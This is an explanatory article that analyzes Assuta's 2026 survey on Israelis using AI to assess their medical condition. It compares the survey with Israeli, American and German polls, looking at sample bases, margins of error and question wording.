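# The Assuta survey on Israelis' use of AI to assess their medical condition

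## What did the Assuta survey find, and who published it?

The Assuta survey is an opinion poll on artificial intelligence (AI) and health that Assuta Medical Centers, an Israeli private hospital network, published in January 2026. It found that 54% of Israelis sometimes use AI to assess their medical condition and 56% trust AI interpretations of diagnoses.

Searches in Hebrew and English found neither Assuta's release nor its questionnaire, so the pollster, number of respondents, interview dates, question wording, answer options and any further results are unknown. Other publishers of health surveys commonly give at least some of these details. Pew Research Center states that it questioned 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, for a survey on AI at the doctor's office. In Israel, Globes' *Health survey* reports that the health fund Maccabi polled a representative sample of 1,100 people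 aged 20 to 75 in October and November 2025. Without such details, outsiders cannot check Assuta's figures, though the figures may be correct.

### Assuta, its owner and Israeli health care

The physician Ben-Zion Harel, later a member of Israel's parliament, founded Assuta in Tel Aviv in 1936 with 34 doctors and 74 beds. Its main hospital moved to the north of the city in 2009 and offers surgery and diagnostic tests in most fields of medicine. A 300-bed general hospital in the southern city of Ashdod has also carried the Assuta name since 2017. NVIDIA, a chip maker whose technology Assuta's partners use, reports in an undated blog post, *Top Israel Medical Center Partners with AI Startups*, that Assuta serves more than 1.5 million patients across eight medical centers and performs over 100,000 operations and 800,000 imaging tests a year.

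Assuta is a private hospital network owned by the Maccabi group, which links it to Israel's public health system. Israel insures all its residents through four non-profit health funds (*kupot holim*, often called HMOs): Clalit, Maccabi, Meuhedet and Leumit. The funds also provide their members' care. Under the National Health Insurance Law, in force since 1995, residents pay a health tax that rises with income, and the social security agency distributes money to the funds by a formula based on the number and age of their members. A fund's public income therefore depends mainly on whom it insures, and much less on how often those people see a doctor. Maccabi is the second largest fund, with about 27% of the population.

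Israelis can also use private care, which they pay for themselves or through extra insurance. In *A Million Israelis Waited More Than a Month for a Specialist*, a Hebrew report on the government's social survey, Hadar (2026) writes that 1.2 million people turned to private medicine, mainly to get earlier appointments. More than 300,000 people had waited over three months for an appointment. Walla's *Israelis Love Their Doctors. But They Don't Believe in the Health System* (2026) cites official figures showing 96% satisfaction with family doctors. Satisfaction with the health funds was 89% in a long-running survey supported by the Health Ministry, according to the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *High Satisfaction with the Health System Held Up Against the Background of the War* (2025), which also describes problems with availability and waiting times. Israelis who ask a chatbot about a symptom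 will therefore usually have a doctor already, but may not be able to get an appointment soon.

A hospital network might want publicity from a survey like this, since a striking percentage puts its name in the news for the price of a poll. Assuta also sells consultations, scans and operations, and a finding that half the public assesses its own health with AI could support the message that a real doctor should have the last word. It could equally support the opposite message, that patients are ready for AI in medicine. Assuta has an interest in that message too, because it shares de-identified patient data with more than 20 startups, as NVIDIA reports, and is developing an AI assistant for doctors with Microsoft, according to The Jerusalem Post. Maccabi, which owns Assuta, has different interests. It is a fund that receives money per member, so it saves when people skip needless visits and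 pays more when they come too late. Such interests can affect which questions a pollster asks and which answers reach the press, but only the full questionnaire and results would show whether they did so here.

### What the respondents were probably describing

When a survey asks the general public about "AI", most people will think of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which answers written or spoken questions in ordinary language. Nearly all Israelis are probably familiar with chatbots. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* describes a 2026 study in which 88% of the public used ChatGPT and 82% used Instagram.

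Each chatbot runs on a language model. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training, partly on people's judgments of better and worse replies, teaches the model to answer questions. When a user enters a list of symptoms, the model generates its reply one piece at a time, based on the question and what it has already written. Many chatbots can also search the web and process photographs or documents, so a patient can upload a page of blood results and ask what the numbers mean. Incorrect explanations can be as fluent as correct ones because the same process produces both, and a reader without medical training has little in the text itself to tell them apart.

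Respondents may differ on what counts as using AI. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their links, and a person who reads one about a rash may or may not count it. Both of Assuta's figures are presumably self-reported, so they may not match actual use. People forget, guess, and sometimes overstate their use to seem up to date or understate it to seem prudent.

### Who the percentages are percentages of

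"54% of Israelis" suggests a share of all adults, but survey summaries often omit which group a percentage refers to, and a question about using AI for health may have gone only to people who had already said that they use AI. If the 54% were a share of AI users, and AI users made up 88% of the public (using the ChatGPT figure as a rough stand-in), the share of all Israelis would be 0.54 × 0.88, or about 48%, which is less than a majority.

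This problem is more likely to affect the second figure, because it is most natural to ask people about trust after they have reported using the tool. If the 56% covers only people who use AI to assess their condition, then about 30% of the public (0.56 × 0.54) both use it and trust it. If both figures cover all adults, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 54%, because the two figures add up to 110% and the overlap cannot exceed the smaller one. In that case, nearly all users might trust what they read, or most users might be wary and much of the trust might come from people who have never tried it.

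### How much chance could move the figures

A representative sample is one that a pollster has chosen or weighted to resemble the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Even a perfect one differs a little from the population, simply through who happened to be in it. The margin of error measures that wobble. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the margin at 95% confidence is

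1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, largest when opinion splits evenly. Dividing by n gives the variance of the average over n people, and the square root turns it back into the units of the percentage. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, ranges computed in this way would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 attempts.

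Assuta's sample size is unknown, but we can calculate the margin of error for a plausible one. With 500 respondents and p = 0.54, p(1 − p) is 0.2484. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives 0.0223, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0437, or about 4.4 percentage points.

| Respondents | Margin for either figure | Range around 54% | Range around 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.6 points | 48.4–59.6% | 50.4–61.6% |
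| 500 | ±4.4 points | 49.6–58.4% | 51.6–60.4% |
| 600 | ±4.0 points | 50.0–58.0% | 52.0–60.0% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 50.9–57.1% | 52.9–59.1% |

With 500 respondents, the range around 54% includes 50%, so "over half of Israelis" would go slightly beyond the evidence. Sampling error could be ruled out as the explanation for the majority with about 600 respondents, which would reduce the margin to four points. The published 54% may be a rounded 53.5%, however, which would require about 780. The trust figure of 56% is further from 50%, so about 265 respondents would be enough if everybody answered the question. If only the users in a sample of 500 answered it, they would number about 270, and the range around 56% would run from 50% to 62%.

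These margins are the best case. Weighting usually widens them, because counting some respondents more than others has the same effect as shrinking the sample. The formula also covers only random sampling error, and many pollsters now use online panels, which are standing groups of people who answer questionnaires on a screen. Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, but commercial panels consist mostly of volunteers. People who volunteer for online surveys are likely to be more at ease with digital tools than their neighbors of the same age and sex, and weighting by age and sex does not correct for that. A questionnaire only in Hebrew would also miss some of the country's Arabic speakers. A larger sample does not reduce such errors, so a panel that overstates AI use by six points with 500 members will still do so with 5,000. Whether Assuta's pollster used a panel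 is unknown, but if it did, the bias could easily exceed the margins in the table.

### What the two questions may have meant

The word "sometimes" sets no minimum frequency. It could describe a person who asked a chatbot about a sore knee last spring or someone with diabetes who discusses each week's readings with one. The time window alone can greatly change the result. If each of the 54% asked exactly once a year, at a random moment, only about 4% of Israelis would have done so in any given 30 days; if all of them asked weekly, the 30-day figure would be 54%. In the United States, West Health-Gallup asked specifically about the past 30 days and found that 15% of respondents had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about a diagnosis or medical condition. It would be a mistake to compare that 15% with Assuta's 54% to measure how the two countries differ, because Assuta's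 figure may include anyone who has ever used AI this way.

"Assess their medical condition" is also a loose phrase that could cover deciding whether chest pain warrants an ambulance, reading a cholesterol result, or monitoring an illness that a doctor diagnosed years ago. A survey for an American hospital separated some of these uses, reporting that 62% used AI to understand symptoms, 44% to explain test results, and 20% to prepare for appointments (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2026). The risks differ between uses. A wrong answer about whether to go to hospital can do harm within hours, while a patient will usually see a doctor before acting on a muddled explanation of a cholesterol test.

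The trust question also has a more basic ambiguity, because an "AI interpretation of a diagnosis" may refer to either of two technologies. One is a chatbot that explains (or perhaps disputes) a doctor's diagnosis, as when a patient pastes in a doctor's letter and asks for it in plain words. The other is hospital software that examines a scan and marks what looks like disease. *The CT Looked for One Disease, the AI Found Another* (Gefen, 2026) describes a system of this second type that detected 90% of esophageal cancers on chest CT scans, in some cases months before the diagnosis, and quotes Assuta's head of imaging praising it. Developers build and test such software for a narrow task, and a radiologist commonly reviews its output, whereas a chatbot answers whatever anyone asks, often with no clinician involved. Respondents who had read about AI finding tumors could reasonably say that they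 trust it and still doubt ChatGPT's interpretation of their back pain. The question may well have brought scans to mind, since it came from a hospital network that promotes AI in imaging.

The share of people counted as trusting AI depends on how the pollster groups their answers. The Yeshiva World's *Record One in Three Israelis Now Needs Professional Mental Health Support* reports an Israeli survey, which appears to be Maccabi's, in which 21% had high trust in AI and roughly a third had none. Nearly half fell in between, and counting them as trusting would raise the 21% to about two thirds. Assuta's 56% could combine "fully" and "to some extent", or it could be the share who answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question or agreed with a statement the interviewer read out, a format that tends to raise agreement. Trust in any of these senses doesn't establish reliance, which means acting on what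 the AI wrote. A patient may find a chatbot's account of a diagnosis convincing and still call the doctor before changing a dose.

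## Why do Israeli surveys of medical AI use give such different figures?

Two other Israeli surveys of AI use for health produced figures far from Assuta's 54%, one lower and one higher. Maccabi, the health fund whose group owns Assuta, found in late 2025 that 32% of Israelis use AI tools to obtain medical information. A year later the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research body at the Technion university in Haifa, and three partners reported that 78% of AI users ask it about health. Converting the 78% to a share of all adults removes much of the difference between the surveys. The gap between Maccabi's and Assuta's figures is harder to explain. It is much too large to be chance, and the most likely causes are the form of Maccabi's question and the group that Assuta's percentage describes.

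### What Maccabi measured

Maccabi's figures come from its *Israel Health Index 2025*, which, according to The Jerusalem Post, combines a public survey with medical records of about 2.7 million members and data on their use of digital services. AI was a small part of a long questionnaire that also covered sleep, smoking, exercise and mental distress. Interviewing began immediately after the Gaza ceasefire. The survey is part of a series that Maccabi has used since before the war to track how Israelis view their own health.

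Respondents most often reported looking for medical information through a general internet search (55% according to Globes, 57% according to The Jerusalem Post). Half named doctors and other medical staff, 44% the websites of health funds and hospitals, 32% AI tools and 27% social media. These shares add up to more than 200%, so respondents could evidently name several sources and named at least two on average.

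The 21% trust figure in the Maccabi survey covers only people who trust medical recommendations from AI "to a very high degree," as Globes words it. Globes reports that another 40% trust them moderately, which brings the total to 61%, close to Assuta's 56%. The two surveys concern slightly different things, though, and people may want more certainty before following a recommendation than before accepting an explanation of a diagnosis. Maccabi's percentages appear to cover the whole sample, because The Jerusalem Post reports that a third of respondents have no trust at all. Most respondents had not named AI as a source of medical information, so the trust figures largely describe the opinions of people who do not use it for this purpose.

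Press accounts conflict on whom Maccabi polled. Ynetnews' *War stress shows in PTSD spike and rising smoking, new data reveals* refers to "member survey responses", which would limit the results to the roughly one-quarter of Israelis Maccabi insures. But the same article presents several results as applying to Israelis in general, Globes and The Jerusalem Post describe a survey of the public, and The Yeshiva World reports a representative national sample. A national sample is therefore more likely.

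### What the Neaman Institute study measured

The Neaman Institute surveyed how Israelis find all kinds of information. Its partners were Shenkar, a college of engineering and design; Wikimedia Israel, which supports Wikipedia; and the Israel Internet Association. Trabelsi Hadad (2026), in *78% Ask About Health, Only 25% Write Code*, a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet, reports that the survey covered a representative national sample of 1,226 Jewish and Arab adults. Curiosity was the most common reason for using AI, at 85%, followed by health at 78%, understanding concepts at 71%, tips and advice at 70%, news at 55% and writing code at 25%.

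News outlets disagree about whom these percentages describe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check* gives the 78% as a share of respondents. The Yeshiva World's *AI RELIANCE* (2026) gives it as a share of Israelis who had used AI tools during the previous month, and Trabelsi Hadad also writes of users. The narrower group is almost certainly right. Journalists often drop a qualification when they shorten a press release, but they are unlikely to invent one as specific as "during the previous month". The Jerusalem Post's reading would also mean that a quarter of all Israeli adults write computer code with AI, which seems too high.

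To turn the 78% into a share of adults, we multiply it by the share of adults who had used AI in the previous month:

share of adults who ask AI about health = 0.78 × share of adults who used AI in the previous month

If 70% of adults are such users, the result is 55%, almost the same as Assuta's figure. If 50% are, it is 39%, much closer to Maccabi's. Because the actual share is unknown, the study's 78% is compatible with either of the lower figures.

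Other results narrow the range. Trabelsi Hadad reports that 41% of people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots every day, as do 32% of those aged 35 to 54 and 16% of those aged 55 and over. If the three groups are about equal in size, about 30% of adults are daily users. The Israel Internet Association's own survey of May 2026 gives nearly the same figure. CTech reports that 88% of the public use ChatGPT and that 35% of those users do so daily, or 31% of the public. The share who use AI in a given month must be higher. The Neaman Institute's result would match Maccabi's 32% only if that monthly share were 41%, not far above the daily figure, which seems too low in a country where nearly three quarters of people aged 55 and over use AI at least occasionally. If everyone who uses ChatGPT had done so in the previous month, the Neaman Institute's health figure would be 69% of adults. The true share probably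 lies between 39% and 69%, which puts the Neaman study nearer to Assuta's result than to Maccabi's.

Reports of a larger survey by Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company, show the same confusion over bases. Wolman (2026), in *Not Just a Work Tool*, another Hebrew article for Ynet, reports that AI chatbots have reached 96% of households, while Globes reports that 96% of Israelis use AI tools. A household of six counts even if only one member uses a chatbot, so the share of people who use AI can be much lower than the share of households. Neither report gives the share who used AI in the previous month.

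### How many people check the answers

The most widely reported result of the Neaman Institute study, after the 78%, was that only about 38% compare AI answers with other sources. Here too, the meaning depends on whether the base is all adults or only AI users. People who never use AI have no answers to check, so if the 38% is a share of all adults and 70% of adults are users, 54% of users check (0.38 ÷ 0.70). The Jerusalem Post gives the 38% as a share of respondents, but it gave the 78% in the same way. The question also concerned AI answers in general, and people who don't check an answer about a football rule may still check one about a drug.

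Other results suggest that more than 38% of people check what AI tells them. According to The Jerusalem Post, 55% of Israelis regularly read AI-written summaries and then consult additional sources, while 28% rely on the summaries alone. About two thirds of those two groups combined therefore check further. Part of the difference may be that search pages already show links, which makes checking easier than it is after a chat. In Bezeq's survey, Wolman reports, 42% admitted that they settle for a chatbot's first answers without examining them in depth, so up to 58% look further at least some of the time. None of these questions measures how carefully people check or whether they would notice an error.

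Only 53% of respondents were aware that AI can present incorrect information. Some of the other 47% may have had no opinion rather than believing that AI is always right, and only 41% of all respondents thought its information is generally accurate. Awareness was 61% among people aged 18 to 34 and 41% among those aged 55 and over, and it was 59% among Jews and 29% among Arabs. Chance could produce a difference of about seven points between groups of these sizes, so both gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

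Trabelsi Hadad adds that groups who use AI less are generally less aware of its limits. People may learn about errors by running into them, or people who know more about technology may both use AI more and understand it better. The study measured use and awareness at the same time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The pattern makes the 53% somewhat less alarming, because many who are unaware of errors rarely ask AI anything. It is less reassuring about an older patient who has just started using AI, since an early question may well be about health.

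The gap between Jews and Arabs needs more cautious interpretation. Lower use of AI among Arabs could contribute to it, as could the translation of a question about "incorrect information" or a lack of good explanations of AI in Arabic. CTech's report on the Internet Association survey shows no general reluctance among Arab citizens to use AI. In that survey, 39.6% of Arab respondents were open to using it to help decide how to vote, compared with 22.2% of Jewish respondents. A group that is more willing to take advice from AI and less aware of its errors would be at greater risk from a wrong medical answer, but neither survey reported answers to health questions separately for Arabs and Jews.

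### Why chance cannot explain the gap

Maccabi's 32% and Assuta's 54% are 22 points apart. Two separate samples each carry their own random error, and the margin of error for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Maccabi's margin is 2.8 points, and Assuta's would be 4.4 points with 500 respondents. The margin for the difference is then

√(2.8² + 4.4²) ≈ 5.2 points

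Chance would therefore account for about 5 of the 22 points, so something besides sampling error separates the two results. Even if weighting doubled the variance in both surveys, the margin would rise only to about 7 points. Assuta would have had to interview only about 20 people for a 22-point gap to fall within the margin.

### What the pollsters asked

The obvious difference between the questions makes the gap more puzzling, because Assuta's question is narrower and should have produced a lower figure, not a higher one. Assuta asked about assessing one's medical condition, while Maccabi asked about obtaining medical information, which also includes reading about vaccines, diets or a relative's illness. In the United States, Gallup found that among people who had recently used AI for health, 58% had asked about physical symptoms and 38% about a diagnosis or medical condition. If the 58%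 applied to Israel, only about 19% of adults in Maccabi's survey would have been asking AI about symptoms, widening the gap with Assuta's 54% to 35 points.

The form of the question is a much more likely explanation. Maccabi appears to have asked people to choose their sources from a list, and people tend to choose the ones they usually use. Someone who searches Google every week, calls the family doctor and once asked ChatGPT about a rash might well leave AI out, but could still truthfully tell Assuta's pollster that they "sometimes" use AI to assess their condition.

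Maccabi's own results support this reading. Only half of its respondents named doctors and medical staff as a source of medical information, although every resident has health insurance and almost everyone is satisfied with their family doctor. Far more than half of Israelis must learn something about their health from a doctor at some time, so the 50% is probably the share who consider doctors a regular source. The 32% for AI presumably means the same. This would explain the whole gap if about 41% (22 ÷ 54) of the people who sometimes use AI for their health left it off such a list, which is a large but believable share. In the United States, Rock Health's *One in three consumers is using AI for health questions* reports that most people who use AI for health do so at least weekly, which still leaves room for a large minority of occasional users.

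People choosing from a list must also decide how to classify the AI summaries in search results. Someone who reads one would probably choose "internet search" from Maccabi's list, but may think of the summary when asked only about AI, as in Assuta's survey. Because so many Israelis read these summaries, this could account for a difference of several percentage points.

Differences in the time period covered may also affect the figures, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to test this. No period is known for either Maccabi's question or Assuta's. The Neaman Institute study counted people as AI users if they had used AI in the previous month, but it is unclear whether the health question was also limited to that month. If it wasn't, the 78% could include someone who used AI last week to plan a holiday and asked it about a cough several months ago.

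### Whom the pollsters reached

Online polls miss some Israelis. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research center in Jerusalem, ran its monthly opinion poll in the last week of January 2026, the month Assuta published its survey. Its *Israeli Voice Index, January 2026* (2026) reports that the pollster interviewed 604 people in Hebrew and 151 in Arabic over the internet, and added telephone interviews for groups that are poorly represented online. Those groups are also likely to use AI less. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews, for example, limit their internet use for religious reasons. A poll conducted only online would therefore tend to overstate AI use.

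Poor coverage of Arab and ultra-Orthodox Israelis could explain only part of the gap. Arab respondents made up a fifth of the Israel Democracy Institute's sample. If Assuta interviewed no Arabs, and no Arab Israeli uses AI to assess a medical condition, the figure for the whole country would be 0.8 × 54, or 43%, still 11 points above Maccabi's. If Assuta also missed the ultra-Orthodox, and they are a tenth of adults and none of them uses AI for health, the figure falls to 38%. These assumptions are extreme, and the Arab respondents' openness to AI in voting decisions makes it hard to believe that no Arab Israeli uses it for health. Also, if Maccabi's pollster used the same kind of online panel as Assuta's, the bias would raise both figures and leave most of the gap in place.

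Maccabi's survey excluded people over 75, who probably use AI least. Including them would lower its 32% figure and widen the gap a little, so its age limits don't help explain the gap.

A different base for Assuta's percentage could explain much more of the difference. If its 54% is a share of people who had used AI in the previous month, and they were 70% of adults, the share of all adults would be 38%. This reading is plausible because the Neaman Institute found that 78% of users ask AI about health in general, and fewer would be expected to ask about their own condition. Assuta could settle this by publishing the relevant line of its questionnaire.

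### How much use grew between the surveys

Growth in AI use might explain up to 6 of the 22 points between the Maccabi and Assuta figures. Maccabi's pollster finished in November 2025 and Assuta published in January 2026, so the interviews were at most about three months apart. Rock Health found that the share of American adults who use chatbots for health questions doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. At that rate, Maccabi's 32% would have reached about 38% after three months (32 × 2^0.25). General AI use in Israel seems to have grown at a similar or slower rate. Gemini use rose from 49% to 73% between 2025 and 2026, according to CTech, or about six points every three months, while ChatGPT use rose only about three points in the whole year.

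Growth alone could explain the difference between Maccabi's figure and the Neaman Institute's, which was published a full year after Maccabi's survey. Another doubling would have raised 32% to 64%, more than the 55% of adults that the Neaman Institute's result implies if 70% of adults use AI monthly. Bezeq's survey of 4,280 Israelis aged 13 and over is also consistent with a large increase. Wolman reports that AI use doubled from 48% in 2023, and that 44% of people aged 60 and over act on health recommendations from AI. If the 44% is a share of everyone in that age group, the share of older Israelis acting on AI advice in 2026 was higher than the share of Israelis of all ages who named AI as a source in 2025. However, it may be a share of only those who use AI, and a single question about acting on advice, like Assuta's single question, tends to produce a higher figure than a list of sources.

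The available evidence can exclude some explanations for the gap between Maccabi and Assuta. Chance, growth and poor coverage are each too small to explain it alone, and the narrower wording of Assuta's question would lower its figure, not raise it. Poor coverage combined with the fastest plausible growth would just close the gap, at 38%, but only if Assuta missed every Arab and ultra-Orthodox Israeli, Maccabi missed none of them, and none of them used AI for health. Two remaining explanations need no such assumptions. Maccabi's list may have left out occasional users, and Assuta's percentage may describe AI users only. Both may be true, and the published figures cannot separate them. A pollster could do so cheaply by splitting one sample at random, giving one half the list of sources and the other half the question with "sometimes", and reporting both results as shares of all adults.

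| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Base | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi | October–November 2025 | 1,100 people aged 20–75 | Apparently all respondents | Which sources do you use for medical information? | 32% named AI tools |
| Assuta | Published January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Do you sometimes use AI to assess your medical condition? | 54% |
| Neaman Institute and partners | Published November 2026 | 1,226 adults | People who used AI in the previous month | Do you use AI for answers about health? | 78%, or 55% of adults if 70% are users |
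| Bezeq | Published November 2026 | 4,280 people aged 13 and over | People aged 60 and over, possibly only AI users | Do you act on health recommendations from AI? | 44% |

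## Do people in other countries use AI for health as much?

People in other countries probably use AI for health slightly less than Israelis do, but most of the gap between Assuta's 54% and foreign figures comes from the wording of the questions. About a third of American adults use AI for health in some way, and about a quarter use it to work out what is causing their symptoms. Survey figures in Germany range from 20% to 54%, depending on the question. Several foreign pollsters publish their questions or answer options, so readers can see how much a broad question can raise the reported figure.

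### What American surveys found

The health policy organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults online and by telephone from February 24 to March 2, 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice. This included 29% who had used it for physical health and 16% for mental health, with some using it for both. The most common purpose was looking up symptoms or general information about a condition, which 27% of all adults had done. Nineteen percent had asked AI to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor.

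KFF and Maccabi both found that 32% used AI, but 80% of KFF's respondents said they had consulted a health professional, compared with 50% of Maccabi's. If Maccabi had asked KFF's question, it would probably have found that more than 32% of Israelis used AI.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* draws on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Pew first asked whether people ever use an AI chatbot, and 51% said they did. It then asked those 1,919 people whether they use one for each of eight health reasons, and 34% of all adults said yes to at least one. Four of the eight resemble what Assuta asked about: finding the cause of symptoms (25% of adults), learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), understanding lab results (20%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). The 34% includes everyone who said yes to any of these four,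 so the share of Americans who assess their condition in at least one of these ways is between 25% and 34%. That is the closest American counterpart to Assuta's 54%, and it is at least 20 points lower.

Pew Research Center's results look very different when only chatbot users are counted. Of that group, 50% use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms. If Assuta's 54% is also a share of AI users, Israelis and Americans hardly differ.

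An earlier Pew survey used the word "sometimes", as Assuta did. In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pew Research Center reports that 22% of 5,111 adults questioned in October 2025 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, including 7% who did so often or extremely often. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* adds that 59% never did, which leaves about 41% who did so at least rarely, almost double the share who did so at least sometimes.

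That 41% is also higher than the 34% Pew found eight months later, although health use probably didn't fall in between. In the later survey, Pew asked about health only if people first said they use chatbots. Someone who has tried ChatGPT twice might answer no when asked whether they use chatbots, but would choose "rarely" if given a scale.

### How fast American use has grown

The best evidence of growth comes from Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, based on a survey of 8,000 adults from December 1 to 23, 2025. The share who had ever asked a chatbot for health or wellness information, including treatment options, drug information and diagnoses based on symptoms, rose from 16% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. The 2025 figure has a margin of error of about one point. Because these figures include anyone who has ever done so, the doubling suggests that about as many Americans first asked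 a chatbot about health in 2025 as in all previous years combined. Over the same year, use of older digital sources such as online search grew by three points. The survey was conducted online and in English, so it missed people who are offline or speak little English.

Growth may have slowed since then. If use had kept doubling every year, Rock Health's 32% would have reached about 45% by June 2026 (32 × 2^0.5), but Pew found 34% that month. This is weak evidence, because the two organizations asked different questions. Pew's figures for chatbot use of any kind are more comparable because the wording stayed the same. They rose only from 49% in February 2026 to 51% in June, a difference that could be due to chance.

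### Why one American poll found 62%

*Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (Merck Manuals, 2026) reports that 62% of adults surveyed had used AI tools for medical information, far more than the 32% KFF found. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 adults online from February 26 to March 2, 2026, for Merck Manuals, a publisher of medical reference works. KFF was interviewing on the same days, so growth in AI use cannot explain the gap.

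Some of the difference comes from the time period each survey asked about. Asking whether people have ever used AI also counts those who tried it once and stopped, and asking about a shorter period lowers the figure. West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four US adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days, somewhat fewer than the 32% KFF found for the past year.

For chatbots, however, extending the period from a year to "ever" cannot add 30 points if KFF's respondents are like Rock Health's. Rock Health found that 64% of people who had ever asked a chatbot about health did so at least weekly, so at least 64% had done so in the past year. If the same is true of KFF's respondents, 32% of whom used AI in the past year, at most 50% have ever used it (32 ÷ 0.64), which adds no more than 18 points. Rock Health's own "ever" figure was 32%.

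The rest of the gap probably comes from what Harris counted as AI. Its question mentioned Siri and Google Assistant alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, so a person who had once asked Siri how much ibuprofen to take could truthfully answer yes. Because the question asked about "ever" using AI, it included any use of Siri since Apple put it on the iPhone in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT was released.

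The figures for individual uses support this explanation. In KFF's poll, the most common use accounts for 27 of the 32 percentage points. In Merck Manuals' poll, the most common use was getting information about a specific condition, but only 33% of Americans had done this, so almost half of the 62% had not. Many of them may have used AI only for something minor. In the same poll, 29% of Americans had sought information about symptoms they were experiencing, close to the 27% in KFF's broader category.

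How Harris found its respondents may also have raised the result. Harris reports a Bayesian credible interval, which pollsters generally use when they have not drawn respondents at random. KFF recruited people by randomly selecting addresses and phone numbers, interviewed some of them by telephone, and weighted its results by how often people use the internet.

### Age and income

Younger adults use AI for health more in every American survey that gives a breakdown, but the size of the gap varies.

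| Survey | Youngest group | Middle groups | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 44% (18–29) | 40% (30–49), 32% (50–64) | 17% (65 and over) |
| Rock Health | 45% (Gen Z adults) | 48% (Millennials), 25% (Gen X) | 12% (Baby Boomers), 7% (Silent Generation) |
| Merck Manuals | 77% (18–29) | 77% (30–45), 58% (46–61) | 40% (62–80) |

People in their thirties and early forties use AI for health about as much as people in their twenties, and use falls sharply at older ages. Parenthood may be part of the reason. In Merck Manuals' poll, 83% of people with children under 18 had used AI for medical information, compared with 52% of everyone else.

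Israel's adult population is younger than America's, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Roughly 26% of Israeli adults are under 30, 37% are 30 to 49, 19% are 50 to 64 and 18% are older. If each group used chatbots for health at the rate Pew found among Americans of the same age, the overall share would be about 35%, one percentage point above the American figure.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether the use of AI for health varies with income. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income or education, but its online sample may have left out the poor people least likely to use AI. KFF reports no difference by health insurance status in the use of AI for physical health. Free chatbots remove the price barrier that slowed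 earlier health technology, but Pew's results suggest that other barriers remain.

### Germany and the 23-country survey

The largest international survey does not include Israel. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), by EY, a consulting firm that sells AI services, covers 18,152 adults in 23 markets, including the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the six months before the survey, 26% of respondents had described symptoms to AI and asked what might be wrong, and 26% had used it to get quick health information without seeing a doctor. EY gave every market equal weight, so Ireland affects these averages as much as India does.

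EY's figure for symptoms was 19% a year earlier. The increase since then is weaker evidence of growth than Rock Health's, because the earlier survey (EY, 2025) covered only 15 countries. Some of the increase may come from adding countries where people use AI more.

EY's results for individual countries show how much the total depends on which uses a pollster counts. In Germany, according to osna.fm's *One in Four Germans Turn to AI for Health Advice, Study Reveals*, 20% had used AI to analyze their symptoms and 23% to get quick health information, but 54% had used at least one application in the broad wellbeing category. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Canadians say they’re cautious about AI* (2026) gives 55% for Canada, counting health information, symptom checking and insights from wearable devices together. Both totals are almost identical to Assuta's figure, but they include uses other than self-diagnosis.

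Other German surveys fall between EY's two extremes. The digital industry association Bitkom commissioned telephone interviews with 1,145 people aged 16 and over in September and October 2025. Its *Dr. KI* (2025) reports that 45% asked chatbots about symptoms or general health topics: 10% often, 17% sometimes and 18% rarely. The 27% who did so at least sometimes is close to the 22% Pew found in the United States that October. The health insurer Pronova BKK asked a question nearer to Assuta's. Its *KI-Nutzung im privaten Alltag 2026* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents had at some point sought a diagnosis from AI before going to the doctor.

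| Survey | Place and date | Sample | Period or answer options | Health in general | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | US, February–March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Past year | 32% | 27%, including general information on conditions |
| Pew | US, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | "Ever use" | 34% | 25% |
| Pew | US, October 2025 | 5,111 adults | Scale from "never" to "extremely often" | 22% at least sometimes, about 41% at least rarely | Not asked separately |
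| Rock Health | US, December 2025 | 8,000 adults | Ever | 32% | 18% (56% of users) |
| Merck Manuals | US, February–March 2026 | 2,057 adults | Ever | 62% | 29% |
| EY | 23 markets, published March 2026 | 18,152 adults | Past six months | 26%, without seeing a doctor | 26% |
| Bitkom | Germany, September–October 2025 | 1,145 people aged 16 and over | Often, sometimes, rarely | 27% at least sometimes, 45% at least rarely | Included in the general figure |

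All percentages in the table are shares of the whole sample. The figures for health in general range from 22% to 62%, while those for symptoms range only from 18% to 29%.

### What ChatGPT's records add

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, analyzed anonymized messages for *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) and found that more than 5% worldwide concern healthcare. Of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, one in four asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million do so each day. Unlike survey answers, usage records do not depend on memory or on how a pollster words a question.

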